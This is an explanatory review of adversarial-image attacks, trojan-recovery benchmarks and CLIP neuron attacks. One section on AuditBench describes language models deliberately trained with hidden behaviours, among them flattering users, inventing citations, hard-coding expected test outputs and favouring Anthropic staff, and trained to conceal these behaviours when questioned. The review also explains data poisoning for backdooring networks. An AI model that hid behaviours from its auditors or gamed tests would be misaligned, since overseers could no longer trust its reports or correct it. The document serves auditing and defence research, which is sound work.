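The control in the third row worked more often than SNAFUE, so someone who only wants to fool the classifier would do better to paste in a piece of the target class. SNAFUE is useful for finding objects that nobody would have thought to try.

A more informative control would have been to screen 300 random natural images in the same way, without using synthesised patches to choose them. Without this comparison, it's hard to tell how much the embeddings contribute. Some indirect evidence suggests that the screening accounts for much of the method's success. Screening more natural images improved the results, while changing the number of synthesised patches from 4 to 64 made little difference. The researchers thought the extra synthesised patches were probably redundant, which is also plausible.

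For clothing, the synthesised patches usually worked on more than half of the photographs, but only one of the 1,000 natural patches did. The synthesised patches evidently contained something that their closest natural matches lacked. Someone who named the object in a synthesised patch and used a photograph of that object instead would usually have failed.

For 87 of the 100 clothing pairs, and for all but one of the 5,000 similar pairs, some natural patch produced the target class on at least one photograph. These two results are weaker than they sound. Each pair had 500 combinations of patch and photograph, so even a 1% chance of success per combination would make at least one success almost certain.

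### What selection does to the evidence

Choosing the best patches out of many inflates their measured success. ImageNet's validation set has only 50 photographs per class, so SNAFUE's success rates apparently come from the same photographs that the researchers used to choose the patches. If all 300 candidates for a pair really worked 10% of the time, the highest-scoring one would succeed on about 24% of the 50 photographs by chance.

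Most of the 3,451 must have a substantial effect, because luck of this kind can't turn a 10% patch into a 50% patch. Some would probably fall below half on new photographs, though, since a 40% patch could reach 50% by luck.

The larger problem is that SNAFUE's successes show only that certain photographs of cats make the network classify an envelope as a carton. They don't test the general description, "cats make envelopes look like cartons", which people came up with after looking at the ten patches left from a pool of more than 200,000 images. By then the screening had already removed any cats that didn't work. With the traffic light, the researchers made their guess first and had at most ten attempts, but the test was still fairly lenient. If any odd object has a 5% chance of working per attempt, as assumed earlier, ten attempts would give a 40% chance of at least one success.

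The ten patches may also fit several descriptions. For the pair "redbone" and "vizsla", two dog breeds, several patches shared brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass, and the researchers couldn't say which of these mattered. For "damselfly" and "dragonfly", they saw no common theme.

They also tried to automate the descriptions. One model captioned each patch, and ChatGPT summarised the captions. This worked for the cats and the children. For the red cars and the black and white birds, the summaries named the objects but missed their important qualities. For the parallel lines, ChatGPT found no theme.

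SNAFUE's output is therefore best treated as a list of hypotheses, each of which would be easy to test. For example, a researcher could write down the hypothesis that cat pictures make the classifier label envelopes as cartons, collect cat pictures from outside the pool, and paste them into envelope photographs that weren't used in the screening. Pictures of dogs in similar settings would show whether any furry animal has the same effect. The researchers don't report doing this for any of their findings.

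Researchers can also avoid this problem by deliberately planting an association in the network, so that they know the correct interpretation in advance. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) did this in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. Synthesised feature-level patches and SNAFUE were among the methods that most helped people identify the planted associations.

### Searches with diffusion models

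Casper and colleagues expected their attacks to be limited by the quality of the generator. Diffusion models, which turn noise into a picture through repeated small corrections, now produce much better images than BigGAN. An attacker can steer one by adding a term to each correction:

*s* ∇ log *p*(ỹ | *x*)

This is a strength *s* times the direction in which changing the picture *x* raises the classifier's probability for the target class ỹ.

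Collins, French and colleagues (2025) found in *NatADiff* that pictures made with and without the steering term were almost identical, yet the classifier assigned the target class to the steered ones. The diffusion model had drawn a realistic scene, and the steering had hidden a tiny pixel-level perturbation in it. Such a picture can mislead people who look to it for an explanation of the mistake, because they would describe the visible objects, which had nothing to do with it.

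To counter this, Collins and colleagues averaged the classifier's scores over several transformed copies of each image, since rotating or cropping tends to break fragile pixel patterns. They also steered the images towards a mixture of the true class and the target class. The attacks worked about as often as the best existing ones on the network they were made for, and transferred much better to other networks. But because these images contain parts of the target class by design, the method seems less suited to discovering something as unexpected as the traffic light.

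The closest successor to SNAFUE comes from Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*. They attacked models that answer questions about images, and looked for photographs in which a model reports an object that isn't there. For each object, they optimised the input *C* of a diffusion model, which produces a picture *q*(*C*), to minimise

−log *p*_vlm("Yes" | *q*(*C*)) − log(1 − *p*_det(object | *q*(*C*)))

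The first term is low if the model answers "Yes" when asked whether it can see, for example, a leopard. The second is low if a separate object detector finds no leopard, so it serves the same purpose as the disguise terms.

The researchers then looked for real photographs that also fooled the model. For each of 50 synthesised pictures per object, they retrieved the 20 most similar images from ReLAION-5B, a huge collection of images from the web. When one of these fooled the model, they retrieved 50 more images like it. Across 380 objects and three models, they collected more than 950,000 misleading images in over 19,000 groups. In a sample they checked by hand, 5.2% of the images did contain the object and another 7.8% were ambiguous.

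Augustin and colleagues included a comparison that most earlier work lacked. They asked a language model with no access to the model under attack to guess what kinds of scene might mislead it, then used the guesses to retrieve photographs in the same way. For PaliGemma, the guesses led to 99,300 images, while the pictures optimised using the model itself led to 221,700. The guesses mostly found obvious associations, such as water cannons for "fireboat". Only the optimised pictures led to images of beads for "leopard".

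The second round of retrieval is also a partial test, because it checks whether new photographs that resemble a successful one fool the model too. However, the groups contain only photographs that fooled the model, so their size doesn't show how often similar photographs do so. The test also doesn't explain what the model responds to. The researchers pointed out that some beads have a leopard pattern, but the ones in their group did not.

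The mistakes also depended on the question. When the researchers asked PaliGemma "Is OBJ in the image?", replacing "OBJ" with the object's name, it answered yes for only 31% of the images they had found for it. That wording was close to one used in its training. Images found for one model also often failed to mislead others. On average, Qwen2-VL with 72 billion parameters made the same mistake on 18% of the images found for other models, and Llama 3.2 did so on 11%.

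*Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (Song, Go and Jung, 2026) describes a more recent attack that searches over sentences describing edits instead of synthesising a patch. A language model proposes changes to the background, the weather or the materials and colours in a photograph, and an image editor makes them. The classifier's scores then determine which changes to refine or combine. The search needs no access to the classifier's internal values and uses at most 100 queries per photograph.

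Because the attack is a sentence, it can be tested as a hypothesis on new photographs. Song and colleagues applied the sentences they had found to a separate set of 21,500 photographs from 430 classes. They report that a sentence often works on other photographs of the same class, and sometimes on other networks. This comes much closer to a fair test than counting successes on the photographs used for the search, but it mainly tests whether the sentence works, not which change in the image is responsible. An instruction to add fog also changes the colours, the contrast and the sharpness of edges, and the classifier may be responding to any of these.

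## Recovering triggers that were planted on purpose

Nobody knows exactly what an ordinary network has learned about a class, so researchers sometimes plant a flaw to have a known answer to check an interpretation against. A network with a trojan, or backdoor, has been deliberately trained to associate a trigger, such as a fork, with a wrong class, such as "cicada".

In their 2023 benchmark, Casper and colleagues planted twelve trojans in a ResNet-50 and measured how well different tools helped people identify the triggers.

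### Twelve trojans

They used data poisoning, which means altering a small part of the training data. They took the network through the ImageNet training set twice more, with three kinds of altered example mixed in:

- **Patches.** They pasted a small picture of a smiley, a clownfish, a green star or a strawberry into 1 in 3,000 images and changed the label. They also blurred the patch's edges, so that the network couldn't simply learn to detect sharp edges. These trojans worked on 92% to 98% of validation images.
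- **Styles.** They redrew 1 in 3,000 images in the style of another picture, such as elephant skin or wood grain. These worked 82% to 100% of the time.
- **Natural objects.** They relabelled photographs that already contained a fork, an apple, a sandwich or a doughnut, about 1 in 1,500 for each object. These worked only 31% to 43% of the time.

Half of the patch and style trojans work on any image. The others work only on images of one class, so the green star makes the network label a wallet as an orangutan but should not change its label for a teapot. To train the network to follow this restriction, the researchers also pasted the star into images of other things without changing their labels. These class-specific trojans are the most similar to the baseball and whale example, because their effect also depends on what else is in the photograph.

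The researchers drew the target classes at random, so nobody could guess a trigger from the name of the class. The network's accuracy on normal images fell by 2.9 percentage points.

### From a fork to a cicada

To plant the fork trojan, the researchers ran an object detector over the 1.28 million training photographs and changed the label to "cicada" on roughly 850 of those with a fork. They didn't alter the photographs. After training, the trojan worked 30.8% of the time on validation data.

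They then used nine tools to look for what makes the network answer "cicada". They produced 100 pictures with each tool and kept the ten that best met the tool's objective. One hundred people saw the ten pictures from one tool and chose the word that the pictures reminded them of: car, fork, oven, refrigerator, bowl, laptop, faucet or stapler. Random guessing would be correct 12.5% of the time.

With feature-level patches, the kind that had led to the traffic light, 98% chose "fork". The figure was 90% with ordinary adversarial patches and 71% with SNAFUE, which looks for natural images that resemble synthesised patches. But it was only 1% with a new version of the feature-level method, which retrains the image generator instead of adjusting its latents. That is far below chance, so its pictures must have looked more like one of the wrong answers. For the apple trojan, the new version did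 better than the old one, with 96% against 61%.

All the tools had a large advantage over someone looking for an unknown flaw, because the researchers specified the target class. For the trojans restricted to one class, they also supplied images of that class. A real investigator would have to search many combinations of classes, most of which contain no planted flaw.

### How the nine tools compared

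A separate group of 100 people judged each tool, and a tenth group saw the pictures from all nine at once. For the patch and style trojans, the eight possible answers were images instead of words. The table averages the scores for the four trojans of each kind.

| Tool | Patches | Styles | Natural objects | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-level patches, adjusted latents | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
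| Feature-level patches, retrained generator | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
| SNAFUE | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| Feature visualisation of the class score, CPPN | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| Adversarial patches | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| Feature visualisation of inner units, CPPN | 29% | 10% | 33% | 24% |
| TABOR | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
| Feature visualisation of the class score, Fourier | 12% | 13% | 11% | 12% |
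| Feature visualisation of inner units, Fourier | 11% | 18% | 7% | 12% |
| All nine together | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

TABOR is a method from security research for reconstructing triggers. The four versions of feature visualisation differ in what they optimise for and in how they build the picture. The Fourier versions add up waves, while the CPPN versions use a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position.

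For the "inner units" versions, Casper and colleagues doubled the activation of each unit in the layer before the class scores, picked the ten units that raised the target class the most, and made a picture for each. With CPPN pictures, this helped people less than a picture of the class score did. The researchers suggested that networks recognise a trigger through patterns across many units, and that pictures of ten separate units include much that is unrelated to the trigger. This is a problem for finding flaws by describing units one at a time, although the researchers tested only one way of choosing the units.

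No tool revealed the style trojans. TABOR's pictures were essentially noise, and the researchers suspected that it scored 27% because the noise happened to look more like the right answer than like the other seven. Multiple-choice scores can therefore make a useless picture look informative. All nine tools together beat the best single one by 2 points, which is too small a lead to be statistically significant.

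The trojans restricted to one class were often harder to find. With all nine tools, people identified the two unrestricted patches 72% of the time on average and the two restricted ones 45%. If this holds beyond these four trojans, flaws like the baseball are harder to find than objects that mislead a network in images of any class.

The researchers also tried replacing the people with CLIP, which scored how well each picture matched the eight answers. CLIP's average confidence in the right answer was between 6% and 21% for every tool, and for the fork it never exceeded 5%. At least with this version of CLIP, automatic scoring would have missed most of what people saw.

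### Does the trigger have to be in the data?

Casper and colleagues intended the benchmark partly to support an argument about tools that depend on a dataset, such as the activation atlas. These tools can only show features that the dataset contains. Even when it contains the feature behind a flaw, looking directly at the network's mistakes may work just as well. They argued that synthesis tools can find flaws that no available image would show, because these tools build their inputs from scratch.

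Casper and colleagues tested dataset-bound tools under favourable conditions by giving 16 attribution tools images that already contained a patch trigger. An attribution tool marks the parts of an image that contributed most to the network's answer. The researchers correlated each tool's map with the true position of the patch and compared the result with that of a simple edge detector, which uses no information about the network. In an earlier version of the paper, they reported that 15 of the 16 tools failed to beat the edge detector consistently. The exception was occlusion, which covers parts of the image and measures how the answer changes.

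This score may be too strict. The patch covers about 8% of the image. If the network responded only to one quarter of the patch, say the eyes of the smiley, a map that marked only that quarter would be a perfect explanation, but its correlation with the whole patch would be only 0.48. However, a strict score can't explain why an edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all, did as well as most of the tools.

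The results don't directly show that synthesis tools are better, because the researchers scored the two groups differently. Nobody asked people to name the trigger from an attribution map. Most people shown a photograph of a smiley could probably have named it without a map.

The natural-object trojans also fit the argument poorly, because their triggers are in the dataset by design. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 photographs. If forks are as common there as among the relabelled training images, about 33 contain a fork, and the network would classify about ten of them as cicadas. Someone who looked through all the photographs misclassified as cicadas would have a good chance of noticing the forks. The argument is much stronger for the patches and styles, which an ordinary dataset doesn't contain.

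SNAFUE is an intermediate case. It can only return images from its pool, but it came third overall. It helped 67% of people identify the clownfish patch without having the exact trigger in its pool, presumably because the pool contained something similar enough. In another test, the researchers added the four patch triggers to the pool, and SNAFUE returned the right one among its top ten for only two of the four.

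### The 2024 competition

The researchers then turned the benchmark into a competition at SaTML 2024, a conference on secure machine learning. According to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, entrants could try to beat the 49% record on the twelve known trojans, or find four secret natural-object trojans in the same network using any method. The second task is the better test because entrants already knew the answers to the first and could have adjusted their methods to fit them. The second task also had no list of possible answers, which made lucky guesses much less likely.

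*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that, among four featured entries, Yun's team set a new record with an improved version of the retrained generator. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* had predicted that strongly constrained pictures would help. The ranking fits this prediction, since Prototype Generation, which constrained its pictures the least, came last.

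The guesses for the secret trojans were:

| Entry | Spoon → lawn mower | Carrot → drum | Chair → coho salmon | Potted plant → punching bag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improved generator (Yun's team) | wooden spoon | carrot | chair | flowerpot |
| TextCAVs (Nicolson) | spoon | carrot | chair | potted plant |
| FEUD (Moore's team) | spoon | basket | chair | potted plant |
| Prototype Generation (Tagade and Rumbelow) | spoon | carrot | chair | Christmas tree |
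| SNAFUE (Nguyen) | spoon | barrel | white dog | boxing gloves |

The results are impressive, especially for the chair, which changed the network's answer only 17.6% of the time. Two of SNAFUE's wrong guesses seem closer to the target class than to the trigger, since a barrel resembles a drum and boxing gloves are used with a punching bag.

TextCAVs measures a network's sensitivity to a word for a given class, and doesn't produce pictures. Nicolson trained a linear layer to convert CLIP's vector for the word into a direction in the network's own activations, then used that direction in place of an observed activation in the attribution formula from the activation atlas. Testing the word "carrot" requires no images of carrots, but someone has to put it on the list of words to test. Nicolson got the list by asking a language model for words similar to each ImageNet class.

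"Drumstick" would presumably also have a high sensitivity for "drum", even in a normal network. Nicolson therefore repeated the calculation on an ordinary ImageNet network and looked for words with a much higher sensitivity in the trojaned one. Yun's team also compared the trojaned network with one that had no trojans, so both entries that found all four secret triggers relied on a clean network. Nobody has a clean network when looking for flaws like the baseball, because a second network trained on the same photographs may well have the same flaw.

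The style trojans remained unsolved. In the competition report, Casper and colleagues thought that current tools might not be able to interpret styles, or that people might not be able to recognise these particular styles.

### Language models with hidden behaviours

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used a similar design for language models in *AuditBench*. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as flattering users or inventing citations about AI safety. For each behaviour, they trained some copies on conversations that demonstrate it and others on documents that describe it. They then trained each copy not to confess, using one of two methods, which gave 56 models in total.

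A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, took the place of the human participants. It questioned each model, sometimes with an extra tool, and then listed ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess matched the planted behaviour. With ordinary conversation alone, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. That tool uses another language model to write many different opening texts, which the model under study continues outside the usual chat format.

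Tools that read the model's activations helped less. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, but they did help with one model, which criticises AI regulation when discussing specific laws. The investigator's success rose from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16 after the autoencoder showed features related to AI governance. Writing many opening texts led to success in 15 of 16 runs on the same model.

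The autoencoder sometimes provided the right clue, but the investigator failed to use it. One model cheats on impossible programming tasks by writing the expected test results into its code. For this model, the autoencoder showed a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator still asked generic questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour. The image benchmark would not reveal this kind of failure, because its participants were shown the right answer and only had to recognise it.

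The AuditBench model that comes closest to having a trojan trigger gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. None of the activation-based tools helped to find this behaviour. But when Sheshadri and colleagues had the model write the user's side of conversations, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated users from different companies, and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. Tools for images cannot rely on the model to supply the trigger in this way.

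### Whether planted flaws are too easy

The main objection to all of these benchmarks is that planted associations may be stronger and simpler than the ones a network learns by itself. Casper and colleagues acknowledged that finding trojans may be much easier than finding real bugs. They cited Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, who define the strength of a feature as

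*s*(*k*) = *g*(*k* + 1) − *g*(*k*)

Here *g*(*k*) is how well a network does, on average, on examples with the feature when its training set contains *k* other examples with it. A rare dog breed is a strong feature because one extra photograph of the breed improves accuracy on it a lot, whereas one extra photograph with grass in it changes very little.

Khaddaj and colleagues detect poisoned images with a method that relies on the assumption that a trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. The method works on a range of standard attacks, so the assumption is probably reasonable for those. It seems less secure when the trigger is a fork, which looks different in every photograph. Tagade and Rumbelow found that maximising the class score tended to hide trojans behind the ordinary features of the class, so they changed their objective. This doesn't refute the assumption, because a trigger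 can have a large effect per training image and still contribute little to the total class score.

A trojan's strength also doesn't predict whether people found it. People identified the natural-object trojans most often, though these had the weakest effect on the network, and rarely identified the style trojans, which had some of the strongest effects. The comparison is imperfect because every natural-object trojan works on any image and had words as its possible answers. But it suggests that simplicity matters more than strength, since each natural-object trigger is a single thing with a common name. The detector that responds to both baseball stitching and a shark's teeth has no such name, and the benchmark provides little evidence of how well a tool would reveal it.

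In *AuditBench*, difficulty depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged over the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model, which had learned the behaviour from documents. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest type, which had learned from demonstrations and received the stricter training against confessing. On that type, no tool did much better than ordinary conversation. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that even these models may be easier to investigate than ones whose bad behaviour emerged more diffusely.

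The organisers reply in the competition report that trojans offer a "basic sanity check". If a tool can't reveal a strong association with a fork, there is little reason to trust it to find a subtler flaw. That seems right, but it makes a good score only a minimum requirement. Another partial reply, from Khaddaj and colleagues, is that there is no sharp distinction between planted and natural triggers. They planted a trojan by pasting hats onto ImageNet photographs of cats without changing any labels, and hats then pushed the network towards "cat" on other images. They also found that a tennis ball works as a trigger in ordinary ImageNet networks without being planted.

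Another problem is that the planted trigger may not be the only input that activates the trojan. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, found a direction *d* for the trojan by subtracting a network's average activations on clean images from its average on images with the trigger. They then searched for small pixel changes that produce the target class and also move the activations along *d*. These changes look nothing like the planted trigger but use the same internal mechanism. After defences had reduced the original trigger's success rate to chance, these alternatives still worked more than 90% of the time.

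They tested this only on small image classifiers, with changes that people couldn't interpret. But it means a low score in the survey is ambiguous. A tool may have produced a picture that activates the fork trojan without looking like a fork, or one that shows a flaw nobody planted, and the survey would count either as a failure. Measuring how far each synthesised patch moves the activations along *d* would help distinguish these cases.

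A network may also learn something other than the rule its makers intended. In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Casper describes an earlier contest to recover the rule he had used to label pairs of numbers for a small transformer. The researchers who solved it explained how the network worked, but they didn't find his rule.

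## Generated images that exploit CLIP neurons with several meanings

One neuron in CLIP pushes the model's output towards both "yacht" and "cabriolet", a convertible car, although nobody planted the link. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, automated the search for such overlaps and used them to generate pictures that CLIP misclassifies. The baseball and traffic light attacks needed a person to notice something odd in an image, but here a program describes each neuron with a list of words, and other programs turn those words into pictures.

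The model was ViT-B-32, a CLIP vision transformer with 12 layers. The neurons are in its MLP layers, and later attention heads carry the neurons' contributions from each image patch to the class token.

### Three ways to measure a neuron's effect

A neuron's direct effect is the part of its contribution to the class token that doesn't pass through any later layer. In *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (2024), the same three researchers had found that the direct effects of CLIP's MLP layers are nearly constant across images, so they do little to help distinguish a horse from a car.

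A neuron's indirect effect is its total influence on the network's output. Researchers measure it by replacing the neuron's activation with its average, running the rest of the network and checking how the output changes. An important neuron may look useless in this test because many neurons encode the same concept and later layers can compensate for the change.

The second-order effect lies between these two. It counts what the neuron adds to each position in the image and what the later attention heads carry from there straight to the output:

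φ(*I*) = Σ *p*ᵢ(*I*) *a*ᵢ(*I*) · *PWw*

The sum runs over every position *i* and every head in a later layer. *p*ᵢ is the neuron's activation at position *i*, and *a*ᵢ is the head's weight on that position when it updates the class token. *w* is the vector the neuron adds per unit of activation, *W* is the head's transformation of that vector, and *P* converts the result into the space CLIP uses for both images and text.

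Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 on one patch and 0 elsewhere, and a later head gives that patch a weight of 0.3. The neuron then contributes 0.6 times the fixed vector *PWw* through this head. If no later head attends to the patch, the neuron contributes nothing, however active it is.

When the researchers replaced all second-order effects in layer 9 with their averages, accuracy on ImageNet fell to 29.6%. Replacing the indirect effects instead lowered it only to 52.3%. This difference doesn't show that the second-order effect is the more accurate measure, because averaging it out removes the neurons' contributions without letting later layers respond, as they would in a real attack. But the second-order effects were also much simpler. The first principal component, the direction along which a neuron's effects vary most, explained 48.2% of their variance, compared with 11.0% for the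 indirect effects.

The second-order effects were largest in layers 8 to 10, and each neuron's effect mattered for less than 2% of images. In a larger CLIP model, ViT-L-14, the effects were spread over more layers, but the other properties were the same.

### From a direction to a list of words

To describe a neuron, Gandelsman and colleagues first reduced it to a single direction *r*, the first principal component of its largest second-order effects. They approximated the effect on any image as

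φ(*I*) ≈ *x*(*I*) *r* + *b*

where *x*(*I*) depends on the image and *b* is the neuron's average effect. Replacing all the effects in a layer with this approximation hardly changed CLIP's accuracy, even though about half of the variance in layer 9 lies outside it. For an attacker, this means that anything that activates the neuron pushes the output in roughly the same direction. If yachts and convertibles both activate it, a yacht will push the output towards "cabriolet" as well.

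Because *r* lies in the space that images share with text, they could write it as a weighted sum of text vectors:

*r* ≈ Σ γⱼ *M*_text(*t*ⱼ)

A sparse coding algorithm chose up to 128 texts *t*ⱼ for each neuron and gave every other text a weight of zero. The texts came from the 30,000 most common English words, or from about 28,000 image descriptions written by ChatGPT. With 128 texts per neuron, CLIP's accuracy came close to the original. These are some of the results for layer 9, with a minus sign where the direction points away from a text:

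| Neuron | Top four words | Two of the top image descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | snowy, frost, closings, advent | falling snowflakes; − a bucket on a construction site |
| 2137 | refreshments, gelatin, sour, cosmopolitan | a lime garnish; − lifeboat equipment |
| 2914 | motorhome, yacht, cirrus, cabriolet | a stretch limousine; the neck folds of a Bullmastiff |

The researchers took neuron 2914 as an example of a neuron with several unrelated meanings, but this is debatable. Its top descriptions also include a pinstriped suit and a celebrity endorsing a brand, so most of the list, though not the Bullmastiff, would fit a single theme of expensive things. The words can also be ambiguous. "Cirrus" is a type of cloud, but it is also the name of a Chrysler car, which fits this neuron better. An image generator given the word would probably draw clouds.

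These descriptions are based on how a neuron's activation affects the model's answer, whereas *Network Dissection* and the formulas of Mu and Andreas describe a unit by what activates it. Gandelsman and colleagues therefore had to check separately that the named concepts activate the neurons. They looked at the ten images on which a neuron had its largest effects, and the objects in them matched the descriptions.

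They also used neuron activations to locate objects in images. They took the 200 neurons in layers 8 to 10 whose directions best matched a class name, averaged their activations at each point in the image, and used the averages to mark where the object was. This classified 78.1% of pixels correctly as object or background, compared with 76.5% for the best earlier method in their comparison. So neurons that push towards a class tend to be active where the object is. But the attack depends on individual neurons also responding to their second or third meanings, and an average over 200 neurons can't show whether each one does.

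### A horse that CLIP classifies as a car

One of the attacks generates pictures of horses that CLIP should classify as "automobile". The difference between the text vectors of the two classes gives the direction that separates them:

*v* = *M*_text(automobile) − *M*_text(horse)

The attack then works as follows:

1. Pick the 100 neurons in layers 8 to 10 whose directions have the largest dot product with *v*, ignoring its sign.
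2. Give every word *j* the score Σ γⱼ ⟨*v*, *r*⟩, summed over these neurons.
3. Filter out synonyms of "automobile" and keep the 25 words with the highest scores.
4. Have the language model Llama 3 write 50 short image descriptions that contain "horse" and as many of the 25 words as possible, but not "automobile".
5. Discard any description that names the wrong class anyway, choose ten of the rest at random, and generate ten pictures from each with the image generator DeepFloyd IF.

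Neuron 2914 would be a natural choice for the first step, though the researchers don't list the neurons they used. Suppose its dot product with *v* is 0.5 and its weight for "yacht" is 0.3, which adds 0.15 to the score of "yacht". Suppose another neuron, which pushes towards "horse", has a dot product of −0.4 and a weight of −0.1 for "yacht", which adds 0.04. This contribution is positive because a direction that points towards horses and away from yachts also links yachts with cars. With a total of 0.19, "yacht" might be among the 25 words, and Llama 3 might then describe a horse beside a yacht.

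The same neuron would be less useful for getting a ship classified as a car. It pushes towards both classes, so its dot product with the difference between them would be small. A good neuron for the attack pushes towards the wrong class more than the true one and also responds to some third thing.

CLIP influences the pictures only through the list of words. Unlike the steering in *NatADiff*, the list can't hide a pixel pattern in the scene, so whatever misleads CLIP is more likely to be something a person can see.

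### Success rates and comparisons

The researchers made 100 pictures for each pair of classes and repeated the experiment three times. CLIP had to choose between only the two classes, which makes the attack easier. The table shows how many pictures out of 100 fooled it, with the standard deviation over the three runs in brackets:

| True class → wrong class | Random neurons | Indirect effects | Similar words | Second-order effects |
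|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog → deer | 0.3 (0.5) | 6.3 (4.8) | 3.3 (0.9) | 22.7 (0.5) |
| bird → frog | 0.3 (0.5) | 1.0 (1.4) | 5.0 (2.9) | 8.0 (4.5) |
| ship → truck | 0.0 (0.0) | 0.0 (0.0) | 0.0 (0.0) | 5.7 (0.9) |
| ship → automobile | 1.3 (1.9) | 0.0 (0.0) | 1.3 (0.9) | 7.0 (4.5) |

For horses and cars, the attack succeeded on 5.3% of pictures. Four of the five success rates are therefore below 10%, and only the dog pictures fooled CLIP often. Any given picture will usually fail, but the attack takes few enough resources that it can still produce many misleading pictures.

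The rates include pictures that failed to fool CLIP. SNAFUE kept the ten best of 300 natural patches, whereas Gandelsman and colleagues chose descriptions at random and didn't select pictures for their effect on CLIP. They don't explain why they measured these five pairs out of the 90 ordered pairs possible with the ten classes of their dataset, CIFAR-10. They also show pictures that make CLIP confuse traffic signs such as "stop" and "yield", but give no rates for them.

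The most important comparison for judging the neurons is with a baseline that skips them and uses the words whose text vectors are most similar to *v*. The typographic attacks on CLIP lacked a similar test. For dogs and deer, the words from the neurons worked about seven times as often as the baseline words, so the neurons contributed something. For birds and frogs, the difference is small enough that three runs could easily produce it by chance.

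The standard deviation of 0.5 for the dogs is misleadingly small. With a success rate of 22.7%, runs of 100 independent pictures would typically vary by about 4 percentage points. The three runs probably agreed so closely by luck, but the lead over the other methods is far too large to be due to luck.

No baseline used randomly chosen concepts. The closest is the column for random neurons, whose pictures use words from the descriptions of 100 random neurons. The researchers say they otherwise repeated the same process, so the words would still be the ones with the highest scores for the wrong class among those neurons. Words drawn at random from the 30,000 would presumably do no better. The random-neuron pictures also suggest that clutter alone rarely confuses CLIP, since they fooled it at most 1.3% of the time.

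The generated pictures also have no baseline without the added concepts, whereas the altered photograph of the whale can be compared with its original. A researcher could approximate a baseline by generating each picture again from the same description and random noise, but without the added words.

Gandelsman and colleagues suggest comparing interpretability methods by the success rate of the attacks they produce, since a better understanding of the neurons should lead to better attacks. Their table already compares second-order and indirect effects this way. But the success rate also depends on what the image generator can draw, so a method may correctly link a neuron to "governance" and still lead to no usable picture.

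### Whether the pictures still show a horse

A generated picture is a fair test only if it shows the true class and not the wrong one. If the generator leaves out the horse, or adds a car in the background, CLIP is not wrong to choose "automobile". This risk is substantial because Llama 3 is instructed to include as many of the listed objects and animals as possible in one short description, and image generators may omit or blend objects in crowded scenes.

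The instructions also require every description to include the true class and prohibit the wrong class, its synonyms and its plural. Finally, the researchers checked the pictures by hand and removed those that contained the wrong class or lacked the true one.

The paper doesn't report how many pictures were removed, or whether the person checking them knew CLIP's answers. If 30 of 100 pictures were removed and 7 of the remaining 70 fooled CLIP, the success rate would be 7% of all pictures but 10% of the valid ones. Someone who knew CLIP's answers might judge the successful pictures more leniently, for example when a dog had a slightly deer-like head. A second person could have labelled the pictures without seeing the class names or CLIP's answers.

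The filters also leave in words that are merely associated with the wrong class. "Antlers" isn't a synonym of "deer", so it passes the filters, but an image of a dog with antlers would test an ordinary association rather than a neuron's double meaning. The researchers report that their method links "elephant" with "dog", which is a better example of a double meaning, though both are animals.

They also used heatmaps to see which parts of the pictures contributed most to the wrong answer. In the examples they show, the added objects contributed most and the true object least. This supports the claim that the objects misled CLIP, but it doesn't show that they did so through the 100 chosen neurons. The paper doesn't report a direct test of this, which would average out the second-order effects of those neurons on the successful pictures and check whether CLIP returned to the right answer.

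The researchers note that their analysis leaves out two effects. A neuron can change where later heads attend, but the second-order effect is calculated with the attention weights held fixed. Neurons can also affect one another. A neuron that pushes towards "dog" may stay inactive when another pushes towards "frog", which could be one reason so many of the images fail.

### Smaller components and other ways to find mistakes

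A component smaller than a neuron might have fewer meanings. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) pairs each neuron with one of the attention heads that carry its output. Some pairs seemed to have fewer meanings than whole neurons, but others still had several. The method covers only the last layer of CLIP's convolutional versions. OpenAI's researchers found the neuron for piggy banks and dollar signs in that layer, so the method might show which heads carry that neuron's effect to the output.

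It is hard to measure how common such neurons are. *CoE* (2025) found more polysemanticity in a CLIP ResNet-50 than in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The paper suggests that part of the difference arises because the test images came from ImageNet, which differs from CLIP's training data. It also points out that CLIP learned from many more categories, so each of its concepts may have to cover more.

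Models that answer questions about images also have neurons with several meanings. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) shows one that responds strongly to both doughnuts and carrots, which makes it an obvious candidate for this kind of attack. It also shows that a description of a neuron can easily be wrong. Given five whole pictures that activate one neuron, a model described it as responding to indoor settings or rooms. When the pictures also showed where the neuron was active, the description became "things related to lamps". An attacker who relied on the first description might generate a room without a lamp and conclude that the neuron didn't matter.

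*From What to How* (2025) traces CLIP's mistakes back to the components responsible. It takes images that CLIP confidently assigns to the wrong class and automatically flags components that contributed far more than they do for real members of that class. People then inspected the flagged concepts and found over 220 failure cases, caused by misleading objects, written words, or ambiguous class names such as "crane", which can mean a bird or a machine. CLIP resisted misleading objects better than ordinary linear classifiers did, but it did significantly worse with ambiguous names and written words. Larger CLIP models did better overall, so the rates for ViT-B-32 may overstate how well the attack would work on them.

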